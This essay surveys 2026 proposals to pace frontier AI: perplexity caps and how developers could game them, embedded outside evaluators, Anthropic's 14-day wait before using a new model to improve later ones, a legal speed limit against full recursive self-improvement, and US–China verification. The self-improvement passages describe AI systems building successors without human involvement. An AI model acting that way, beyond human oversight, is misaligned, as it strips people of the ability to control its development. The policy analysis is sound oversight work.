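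Developers could also game the measure. A company now wants its loss to be low, so it has no reason to make a model look worse than it is, but under a cap it would gain by doing so. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z. If it never expected a Z, it would predict ordinary text terribly and so stay under the limit. They nevertheless think that a perplexity limit would do some good as one part of a wider scheme.

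Comparing different companies' models is difficult too. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of one eighth. If one model splits the word into two tokens, its perplexity is about 2.8. If the other splits it into three, its perplexity is 2, though it has predicted the word no better. Scoring by letters instead of tokens would fix this. But OpenAI tests its models on its own private code, so a fair comparison would also need a shared test text, and someone would have to keep it secret from the companies so they couldn't train on it.

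The larger gap is that nobody would be checking compliance. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would enforce it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Checking would also require the developer's cooperation, because only the developer can measure the loss of an unreleased model, whereas satellites could count Soviet silos without Soviet help.

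### Evaluators and a speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes starting with verification. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the team could report incidents, check whether the company kept its promises, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Coordination with authoritarian governments would come last, as far as anyone could verify it. Amodei does not want to halt training. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

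Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Later that month, six AI companies signed an agreement with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing yourself.

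Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also doubts that the industry can restrain itself, noting that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public.

The nuclear power industry offers some support for both men. Ferguson recalls that after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, every American nuclear utility joined a new industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Companies can therefore police one another to some extent, but these utilities also had a government regulator that could shut down their plants.

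By November Amodei was asking for a law, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It also proposes measures to pace AI development and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Amodei's proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days instead of 14, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

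A fixed wait has the most effect when progress is fastest. If each generation of AI takes six months to produce the next, a 14-day wait adds about 8% to the cycle. If the cycle has shrunk to ten days, the same wait more than doubles it, and a 75-day wait would stretch it to 85 days. Anthropic's own rule therefore slows the company little today, but a similar rule could slow a runaway a great deal. Much would depend on how the rule defines a new model, because a loose definition would let a developer keep improving an old one in small steps and never have to wait. The rule also limits what a company does with its own system on its own computers, so only somebody inside would notice a breach.

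The international part of the plan is the weakest. Amodei wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Beijing could easily see this as a request to accept limits from a country that intends to stay ahead, which is how the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. Washington could answer that each side would keep its own AI, whereas Baruch wanted international control of all dangerous atomic activities.

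American companies would also have to consider whether to admit Chinese evaluators. The INF Treaty worked partly because Soviet inspectors could watch an American factory without learning how to build its missiles. An evaluator with an employee's access would learn far more. In a 2024 study from Hatz's review, Ding found the same difficulty in nuclear safety, where sharing the more complex technologies required a lot of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

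The US and Chinese governments would need a way to check whether someone had broken a limit without revealing much else. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification technology would let both countries slow down without naive trust. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the talks with China to prepare verification measures now, before an agreement depends on them.
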